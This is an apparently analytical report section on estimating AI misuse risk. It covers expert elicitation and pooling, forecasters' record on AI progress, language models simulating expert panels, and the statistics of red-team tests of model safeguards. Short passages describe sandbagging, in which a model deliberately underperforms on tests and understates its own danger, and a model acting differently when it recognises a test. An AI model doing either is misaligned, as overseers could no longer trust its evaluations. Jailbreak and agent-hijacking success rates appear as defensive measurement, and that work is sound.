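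Cross-validation deals with part of the problem. The analyst sets the weights using some of the seed questions, tests them on the rest, and repeats this with other splits. Ten questions allow 1,022 splits. Eggstaff and others did this in 2014, and *Respectability looming for expert judgment* presents the results for 62 studies as clear support for performance weights. It comes from Resources for the Future, an American research institute where Cooke has worked. But these tests still use Cooke's formula, and each part of a small set of questions gives only a rough measurement. Calleo adds that if the seed questions share a cause, a random split puts the same surprise in both parts and favours experts who happened to anticipate it.

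In a study for the World Health Organization, Aspinall and colleagues analysed the judgments of 72 experts on how people catch diseases from food, using 10 to 15 seed questions per panel. Only four experts scored above 0.05 for calibration. Experts who gave narrower ranges tended to be less well calibrated (rank correlation −0.40), so weighting people by their own confidence would have made the results worse.

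Averaging each panel's distributions with equal weights gave acceptable calibration, but the average information score fell from 1.56 for individuals to about 0.5 for the panels. Performance weights raised it to 1.14 with little loss of calibration. They beat equal weights in 69% of the 112 distinct panels, compared with 97% in the earlier professional studies. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the difference to compromises in how they ran the study, which was remote and involved experts and interviewers new to the method.

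Calleo's simulations avoid the circularity by testing the weights on new questions with a separate measure of accuracy. Performance weights without a cut-off reduced the error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights with the optimised cut-off reduced it little or not at all, because they gave almost all the weight to one or two experts. Correcting for related questions made the calibration scores more accurate but did not improve the forecasts, and sometimes made them slightly worse. A quarter or half of the simulated experts were miscalibrated by design, and a real panel may be different. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) likewise found that, on panels of language models, Cooke's weights had the clearest advantage when some members were unreliable.

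With a panel of nine ransomware specialists, the safest course is to calculate the result once with equal weights and again with performance weights that use no optimised cut-off. If the two results fall on different sides of a threshold, the decision depends on a few seed questions, and the developer should know that.

### Means, medians and odds

When experts give only single probabilities, the organiser must choose how to combine them. If one expert says 1% and another says 20%, the mean is 10.5%, but the geometric mean of odds gives a much lower figure. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 0.0101 and 0.25. The square root of their product is about 0.050, which converts back to a probability of 4.8%.

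With more experts, the median becomes a third option. In this example, the second and third panels each change one answer from the first:

| Five experts' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 5.8% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% | 13.8% | 2% | 4.2% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% | 5.6% | 2% | 0.5% |

One very high estimate can dominate the mean, and one very low estimate can dominate the geometric mean of odds, which drops to zero if any expert answers zero. Neither has much effect on the median, which is useful if the expert who gave the extreme estimate misread the question but dangerous if that expert is the only one who has noticed a real threat.

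The choice between the arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose the 1% and the 20% come from rival theories of how criminals use AI, and the organiser considers the theories equally likely to be right. The overall probability is then the arithmetic mean, 10.5%, and the developer should use it to calculate expected losses. If the experts instead have much the same evidence and each expert's odds are off by a random factor, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. It also gives the same result whether the experts' estimates are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. If a trial triples both experts' odds, their pooled odds triple too. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters, since updating first gives 22.9% and averaging first gives 26.0%.

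Quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of gangs, need more care. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that experts' errors in single-figure forecasts of such quantities appear to be very fat-tailed, with enormous errors far more common than under a bell curve. Averages of these forecasts may not converge as more experts are added.

Asking experts for ranges helps even if the organiser only wants one number. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 seed questions, using the simple average of the experts' medians as a benchmark. Averaging their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on the benchmark by 46%, and weighting experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. On these figures, most of the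 gain came from using the experts' uncertainty, which does not require scoring them.

### How soon AI passes a test

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Four of them concerned AI progress, and on all four the participants had given low probabilities to what happened:

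| Outcome | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Faster general progress in AI would explain all four of these failures, so they are not independent. The participants did not underestimate every technology, however. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy considerably, but the institute did not find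 that the median beat the rule either.

In a study of biological risk, AI also reached a test result early. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The specialists' median was 0.3%. They then estimated the risk again under various conditions. If an AI model tested in early 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, their median was 1.5%.

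Most survey participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The specialists' 1.5% is a conditional forecast, and their estimate may differ once the condition is met. Someone who expects a result in 2032 but has to imagine it in 2026 may also imagine that AI in general has advanced much faster than expected, and raise their risk estimate for that reason. When the result arrives, the same person may decide that the test was easier than it looked. The organisers of a conditional forecast should therefore ask the panel again once the condition is met. Forecasts also depend on safeguards. In another condition, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza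 virus, and the specialists' median rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% when they assumed protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

### How much AI helps people

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI's usefulness, which they overestimated. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. Before the trial, 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

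Two groups of forecasters with very different training agreed almost exactly, and both wrongly predicted that AI would save time. METR had offered them $50 or $100 for accuracy, but a forecaster who missed the true ratio of times by 0.5 would still have earned three-quarters of the money. The programmers also expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Yet they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. Seed questions about task length would therefore have made them look skilled, even though they misjudged the effect of AI.

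The programmers worked on large, mature projects, where AI helped less, and the tools soon improved. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). The true saving is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who relied on AI. METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown.

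Specialists also overestimated AI in the laboratory trial with novices described in the first section. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus:

| Group | Prediction with internet only | Prediction with internet and AI |
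|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity specialists | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

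Forecasters have thus tended to expect AI to pass tests later than it did and, in these two trials, to help people more than it did. SaferAI's experts start from a stated test result, so only the second tendency would affect their estimates, and it could make their uplift figures too high. But both trials tested models from the first half or middle of 2025, so people who expect little uplift because of these results could underestimate today's much stronger models.

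### From checkable questions to rare harms

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters held similar views, so weighting by accuracy would have done little to identify the more reliable estimates of rare disasters. Skill may still carry over to long-term questions, but nobody knows yet who is right about them.

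The biology forecasters showed a similar pattern. The median participant put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately put it at 0.18%. Learning the result changed the estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

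Outcomes will not settle such disagreements soon. The chance of ten years without an outbreak is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Going ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.13.

Ransomware forecasts are much easier to test. The baseline in SaferAI's scenario implies about 128 successful attacks a year, so a forecast of a large increase could be proved wrong within a year or two. Attributing an increase to AI would be harder, and Jackson and colleagues warn that in future it may be possible to measure uplift only in trials with recruited participants. Their workshop also did not settle whether superforecasters can estimate how much an AI capability helps with a particular step of an attack.

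### Choosing seed questions for AI risk

*World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but will become known later. One question in that project asked for the rate of a common food-borne infection that a European agency would publish in its next annual report. The experts should have been able to give a range that contained the figure, even without knowing it.

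A release decision may not be able to wait for next year's report. The organiser can instead use results that exist but are still unpublished. For the ransomware panel, each part of the estimate needs its own questions:

| Part of the estimate | Possible seed question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline number of attacks | How many ransomware complaints will the FBI's next annual report count? | A report due soon |
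| Success of one step | In what percentage of last quarter's test attacks on small firms did the testers gain administrator rights? | A security company's private records |
| Uplift | By how many percentage points did access to an earlier model raise testers' success on a mock network? | An unpublished trial |
| Link between score and skill | What percentage of a new set of realistic attacks did a model with a known Cybench score complete? | The developer's own tests |

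The uplift questions matter most, because METR's forecasters did so badly on one, and they are also the hardest to find. One trial can supply several, for instance about different steps or about novices and professionals, but their answers will tend to be high or low together, so ten questions from ten trials would be more informative than ten from one. The organiser should record which trial, model and period each question comes from, so that the analyst can estimate the effective number of questions.

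Seed questions also add to the experts' work. Ten of them require 30 more numbers from people who may already have to give 200 in each round. An organiser who can include only a few should not use them to set weights. Three or four questions about past uplift trials, with the answers revealed before the second round, could still show the whole panel whether it tends to expect too much or too little from AI.

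## Language models as panel members

SaferAI used a human panel for only one of its nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. The full set required thousands of estimates, and few people know enough about both AI and cybercrime to make them. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model play the experts in the other eight scenarios, and also in the ransomware scenario for comparison with the human panel.

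Simulated experts are much cheaper. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put the usual length of a three-round Delphi study at three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. They repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with five simulated experts, which cost about $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Each run took about 11 minutes. (Fritz is also one of the authors of the SaferAI study, so the two projects are not fully independent.)

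### How a simulated panel works

A program sends the same language model several sets of instructions, each of which describes a different expert. These descriptions are called personas. Lorenz and Fritz used a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The panel then follows the Delphi method:

1. Each simulated expert receives the question and the same evidence, such as the baseline and a description of the benchmark task.
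2. It gives a private estimate, with a range and written reasons.
3. Another copy of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without names and without recommending a figure.
4. Each simulated expert confirms or revises its estimate, and the program takes the mean or median.

SaferAI's version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had only one round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates. SaferAI instructed Claude to first analyze what an AI model able to solve the benchmark task could do for an attacker. Claude then had to give the lowest and highest plausible values, check for over- and underconfidence, and consider what the figure would mean in practice. One human specialist reviewed all the results for implausible values.

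### Testing estimates that have no answer key

Nobody can score a panel's answers about uplift directly, so Lorenz and Fritz look for signs that would disqualify the method. A reliable panel should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence. They treat sensible reasoning and agreement with human panels as supporting evidence.

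The researchers used benchmark scores as the known answers. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the scores and descriptions of the others, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. They used Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, which covers 1,507 software flaws.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true scores (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Average error in percentage points (GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1) | Error from guessing the average of the visible scores |
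|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

Memorized scores do not explain these results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models for the Cybench scores without supplying any other data, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4.

The panels also responded to evidence. When the researchers hid the names of the benchmark and the AI systems, the correlation was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. A negative correlation is expected in this case because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that guesses near that average guesses low when the hidden score is high. With full information, the correlation rose to 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the improvement came from naming the AI systems, while describing the benchmark made little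 difference.

The test therefore mainly shows that the panel can rank AI systems by strength and place another one among them. Estimating how much a capability helps a criminal is a different task, with no neighbouring values to work from. Even on CyberGym, the largest deviation came where the hidden system outperformed every system the panel had seen, which is much the same situation a developer faces when assessing a new frontier model.

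The stated ranges did worse than the estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. An assessor who treated them as 90% ranges would understate the uncertainty.

### Comparison with human panels

SaferAI tested simulated experts in four ways before using them widely (Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-simulated expert judgement for quantitative AI risk estimation*). According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts' estimates reflected how hard the Cybench tasks were, rose with the difficulty of the hardest task an AI model could solve, and moved in the right direction when the attackers or the defences changed. The estimates also agreed closely with those of one of the two human groups in the pilot.

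That last result offers limited reassurance, because a simulated panel can agree with one group of human experts without showing that the group is right. SaferAI's simulated experts resembled the more conservative human experts, who expected less uplift. In the later study, GPT-5.1 came closest to Group A, which expected more, with an average difference of 5 percentage points. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points.

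In the ransomware scenario, SaferAI's simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans'. These differences multiply, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

Lorenz and Fritz found the same weakness with quantities, but not always in the same direction. The table shows the median estimates for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark task, with the product of the two medians in the last row:

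| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts in all | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Opus 4.1's estimates imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates tended to be lower than the humans' and Opus 4.1's far higher, so an assessor cannot correct simulated panels with one standard adjustment. The human estimates are not a reliable benchmark either. In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied, human forecasters expected AI to help novices far more than it did.

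SaferAI's simulated experts had other faults. They sometimes estimated a lower uplift for a harder task, as one human expert had in the pilot. The human panel grew less certain as the hypothetical AI model became more capable, but the simulated panel did not.

Narrow ranges can make AI appear to reduce risk, as it did in two of SaferAI's scenarios. Suppose the baseline number of groups is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40. A common formula gives the most likely value four times the weight of each limit, which makes the mean 13.5. If a simulated expert also answers 10 but gives limits of 8 and 12, the mean falls to 10. The calculated risk drops by about a quarter even though the most likely value is unchanged. SaferAI thinks this effect contributed to the two decreases, along with estimates that current AI tools would hinder attackers.

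### The ambiguous ransom question

SaferAI's worksheet on ransoms listed a baseline payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000, but experts had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. They could start from $550,000 or from the product of the two figures, $165,000. The human panel started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, and so seemed to predict that AI would cut ransoms to far below the baseline.

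Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the panels' written reasons and their reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. GPT-5.1's written reasons included the arithmetic, but Opus 4.1's mentioned only things like "modest increases", and the $165,000 appeared only in the traces.

Revision made the problem worse. One Opus 4.1 expert had started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, this expert cut its figure to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." The GPT-5.1 expert in the same position kept its estimate and pointed out that the others were probably answering a different question.

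The researchers then reran the question, stating that the amount applied only to victims who pay. All ten first-round estimates for the easiest task were within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's final median stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of difficulty, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median for the hardest task. The clarification removed the misunderstanding but left a real disagreement about how much AI would raise ransoms.

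The human experts may have been the ones who misread the question, since its literal wording favoured $165,000. But the answer has to fit the calculation, and a risk model that multiplies the ransom by the payment rate needs $550,000. Using $165,000 would count the payment rate twice. The lower figure is also exactly 70% below the higher one, so the same confusion may explain SaferAI's largest gap between simulated and human experts. This is only a guess, because SaferAI used a different language model and different instructions.

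The reasons models give do not always explain why their estimates differ. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 mentioned the same limits on the number of groups, such as law enforcement and the capacity of ransomware suppliers, about equally often, but GPT-5.1 estimated 27 groups and Opus 4.1 estimated 175.

Reruns can also include new evidence, but it is hard to tell whether a panel gives that evidence the right weight. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then added observations from a few later years. The new observations differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres, less than their margins of error, but GPT-5.1's median estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a change of this size was justified.

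### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

A persona changes the role a language model plays, but its answers still draw on the same training. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The final panel therefore looked nearly unanimous, although another company's model would have given a clearly different answer.

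Replacing the five cybersecurity personas with five identical superforecaster personas changed the pilot's average estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* report a similar result from a forecasting tournament. Eleven bots all ran on DeepSeek-R1 but searched for information in different ways, and their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences.

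If the errors of five copies of a model have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the copies reduces the typical error by only 4%. Using models from several developers should help more, though those models also learn from much of the same text. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models, not by the spread in the final round.

### Forecasting contests in 2026

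Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on questions about real events whose outcomes later become known. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the tie applies only to the best bots.

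The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots. In the summer of 2025, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. De Neufville, who was then working with an AI forecasting company, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a bot led the contest on 20 August 2026. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI system had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

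In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported much the same result on another test. However, some of ForecastBench's questions come with a current market price. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had seen and that none demonstrably beat it, so a forecaster could do well by copying. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, and that contest questions are short-term. Good Judgment sells the superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest, but both objections apply to risk assessment, where no market sets a price on, for example, how much an unreleased AI model would help a ransomware gang.

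The gang question is also conditional, since it asks what would happen if criminals had a certain AI model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and puts conditional questions first on a list of what researchers still need to test. The contests are good evidence that a language model can weigh public information about near-term events, but much weaker evidence that it can estimate uplift.

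### AI estimating the risk of AI

SaferAI took Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score as the state of the art and used the same model to estimate how dangerous an AI system with that score would be. Language models also ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty and wrote the persona descriptions. If these models make the same error about what AI can do, it could affect several parts of the calculation.

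A language model on the panel will probably lack information about recent AI progress. GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024, so its information about AI is out of date unless the evidence pack updates it.

A more serious possibility is sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately does badly on a test. Murray and colleagues warn that if testers fail to measure a model's full ability, for any reason, every risk estimate based on the tests will be too low. If the sandbagging model were also on the panel, it could give low estimates of its own danger, and its low test score and low estimates would seem to confirm each other. Neither study reports that this happened. Still, a developer should not let a new model, or a closely related one, assess the new model's risk. One simple check would be to give a panel the same evidence twice, attributing it first to a model from the panel's own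 developer and then to a competitor's model.

Public acceptance is a separate problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that the question of who builds and validates risk models cannot be cleanly separated from the technical questions. Unlike a human specialist, a simulated one cannot declare a conflict of interest or answer a regulator's questions in person. It has no reputation to lose, and the ten years of experience in its persona are fictional. Because a panel costs only $11, a developer could also be tempted to run it fifty times in private and publish the lowest result. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the language model, the instructions and the number of runs in advance, and requiring the developer to publish every run.

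### Mixed panels

The ransom question is one reason to run a simulated panel first, as a rehearsal. It could expose ambiguous wording within minutes, before human experts spend weeks on the questions. The human experts could then concentrate on the number of groups, the number of attempts and the harm per attack, where simulated panels have been least consistent. Language models could estimate the chances of success at individual steps, and a few people should also estimate a random sample of those steps without seeing the simulated answers.

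Giving every answer equal weight would be a mistake, because five copies of one language model on a panel with nine people would have 36% of the weight but add little more information than one copy. The analyst could count the copies as a single member, which would reduce their share to 10%, or report the model's and the people's answers separately. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) takes the second approach, publishing forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems side by side, with the AI systems' reasons.

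For the ransomware decision, separate figures for each panel would show the developer whether the choice of panel matters. If the human, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 estimates of the extra harm are all above the threshold, the developer can act without deciding which estimate is best. If only the Opus 4.1 estimate is above it, the decision depends largely on whether AI would bring in 20 new gangs or 165.

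## Red-team tests at the boundary of acceptable behaviour

SaferAI's panels, human and simulated, estimated what criminals could do with full access to a model, but most commercial models have safeguards, such as monitors that block answers or suspend accounts and training that makes the model refuse criminal requests. To find out how much help a ransomware gang would get despite these safeguards, a developer can ask skilled people to try to get that help from the model with the safeguards on.

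Assessors can organise red-team tests as boundary tests (a descriptive name, not an established term). They first write down which behaviour is unacceptable. Testers then change the conditions step by step, such as the account type or the hours they may spend, and record where the behaviour becomes unacceptable. They might find, for example, that the safeguards withstood eight hours of expert work but failed within forty.

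A benchmark scores models under fixed conditions, which makes the models easy to compare. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. One of the five applies common adversarial techniques, but a determined attacker would go on to try uncommon ones.

Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended exploration, which has no boundary fixed in advance, for finding dangers that the risk model has missed. For instance, an assessor might assume that a model can help with biological weapons only through what it learned in training, and then discover that it can also learn from long documents a user supplies. A boundary test would probably miss this because it checks only for failures that someone has already defined.

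Expert testing is slow and expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes automated tests as quick but often incomplete, and expert-led red teaming as better at probing complex situations and producing evidence that applies outside the test.

### Defining a failure

The rule "The model must not help with ransomware" is too vague to test, since it is unclear whether a general explanation of how gangs work would count as help. In the small-firm scenario, a usable rule would be that the model fails if it supplies a program or instructions that a tester can use to lock the files on a mock company network. Scorers can check this by trying the output on an isolated copy of the network.

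Vague definitions can produce alarming figures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that had tested models on 160 supposedly harmful requests. The study reported that more than 80% of attacks in the political activities category succeeded against two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten requests in that category and clearly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline.

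The definition should also cover how useful the answer is, because an attacker gains little from a model that agrees to everything but writes code that does not run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two steps in rating the failures that outside testers reported. The company first assessed how much prohibited behaviour a method unlocked, then whether using the method made the model less capable. For cyber misuse, it measured this loss with a benchmark of hacking tasks.

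A model that refused every request would pass a test made up only of harmful requests, but it would also refuse security staff at small firms, who need answers to similar questions. The test should therefore also include harmless requests that are close to the boundary. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, included such requests when it tested Astra. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%.

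Testers need conditions ordered by difficulty to locate the boundary. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with 11 challenges and 217 active players. Among active teams, 98.2% completed the introductory challenge and 34.1% completed the last. Some of the drop may be due to lost interest, so a developer's test should assign testers to conditions rather than let them leave when the work gets hard. Changing one factor at a time also helps, because if testers get both a better account and more hours, nobody can tell which made the difference.

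### Testers, access and version

A few hours of testing by beginners would be weak evidence of what a ten-person gang with $1 million could do. The testers should have at least the gang's skills and a comparable amount of time, or some advantage that makes up for having less.

OpenAI gave its testers an advantage over criminals. Four private red-teaming organisations used an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and many of OpenAI's own testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. An hour of testing with this information probably achieves more than an hour of a criminal's work. How much more is unknown, so the assessor should report the hours of testing and the testers' access separately.

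The test result applies to one combination of model, safeguards, account type and tools. For instance, OpenAI gives Astra a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers high risk. A test that found no failures with the stricter setting would not cover a gang using an ordinary account that had not yet attracted attention. The assessor should specify the version before the test and repeat at least part of the test if the developer changes anything.

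### Scoring and stopping

Testers who earn money or reputation by finding failures should not decide what counts as a failure, and neither should the developer's product team. Two people can score each result independently, without knowing which version or condition produced it.

The percentage of records on which two scorers agree can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two scorers read 300 records and each marks six as failures, but only three records are marked by both. They agree on 294 records, or 98%, but in 291 of those they agree that there was no failure. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. A third person should settle the six disputed cases, and the definition of failure probably needs rewriting. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has developed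 statistical models of how reliable evaluators are.

Large tests often use automated scorers, whose errors can distort the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where s is the share of real failures that the scorer catches and f is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as failures. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. With a true rate of 1%, a scorer that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers would report 2.9%. People should therefore check everything the scorer flags, plus a random sample of what it does not.

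A model can answer the same request differently each time, so testers have to repeat their attempts and report how many they made. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an 89% success rate for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one had only one. A method that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison does not show that the new method is better.

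Reporting success rates at several numbers of attempts avoids this problem. The security company Gray Swan did this for Astra, using 1,810 attacks designed to turn an AI agent against its user. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, these figures would imply success rates of about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. But the 8.5% could also mean that attacks succeed almost every time in a few scenarios and never in the rest, in which case further attempts would add little. The success rates after one and ten attempts help distinguish these cases.

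The assessor also needs to fix a stopping rule in advance. If testers stop at the first failure and estimate the failure rate as one divided by the number of attempts, the estimate will usually be too high. If the true rate is 1%, such estimates would average about 4.7%. It is better to complete a planned number of attempts or hours, even after a failure, and to record when each failure occurred.

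### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, so lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

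The 300 failed red-team attempts put an upper bound of 1% on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but a criminal can keep trying. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 attempts if p is 1%. The test therefore does not rule out that a criminal who tried 100 times would probably succeed.

When testers work on long searches, hours are a better measure than attempts. If they find failures at a constant rate λ, the chance of finding none in t hours is e^(−λt). If they find none in 400 tester-hours, the 95% upper bound on λ is about 0.0075 per hour, or one failure every 133 hours. A ten-person gang puts in 400 hours in about a week, and if the true rate were at the upper bound, it would have a 95% chance of success. To show with the same confidence that the gang's chance is at most 10%, testers would need to work about 28 times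 as many hours as the gang, or roughly 11,400, without finding a failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but testers cannot tell from this result.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and the rate is constant, which is seldom true of red teaming.

- Testers repeat themselves. If ten people make 30 attempts each and the results of one person's attempts have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 4%. A test without failures contains no information about this correlation, so the assessor has to take it from earlier tests or assume a value.
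- Testers adapt. They learn from each refusal, so their chance of success can rise as they go on. If a method takes 50 hours to develop, 400 people working for an hour each may never find it, while one team working for 400 hours might.
- New methods appear. The bound describes what these testers could do at the time, and someone could publish a better method the next day.
- Some conditions get little testing or none. Spreading 300 attempts evenly over 20 conditions leaves 15 for each, which gives an upper bound of 18% for any one condition. For a condition outside the test there is no bound at all, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in real use.

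### Public contests and government tests

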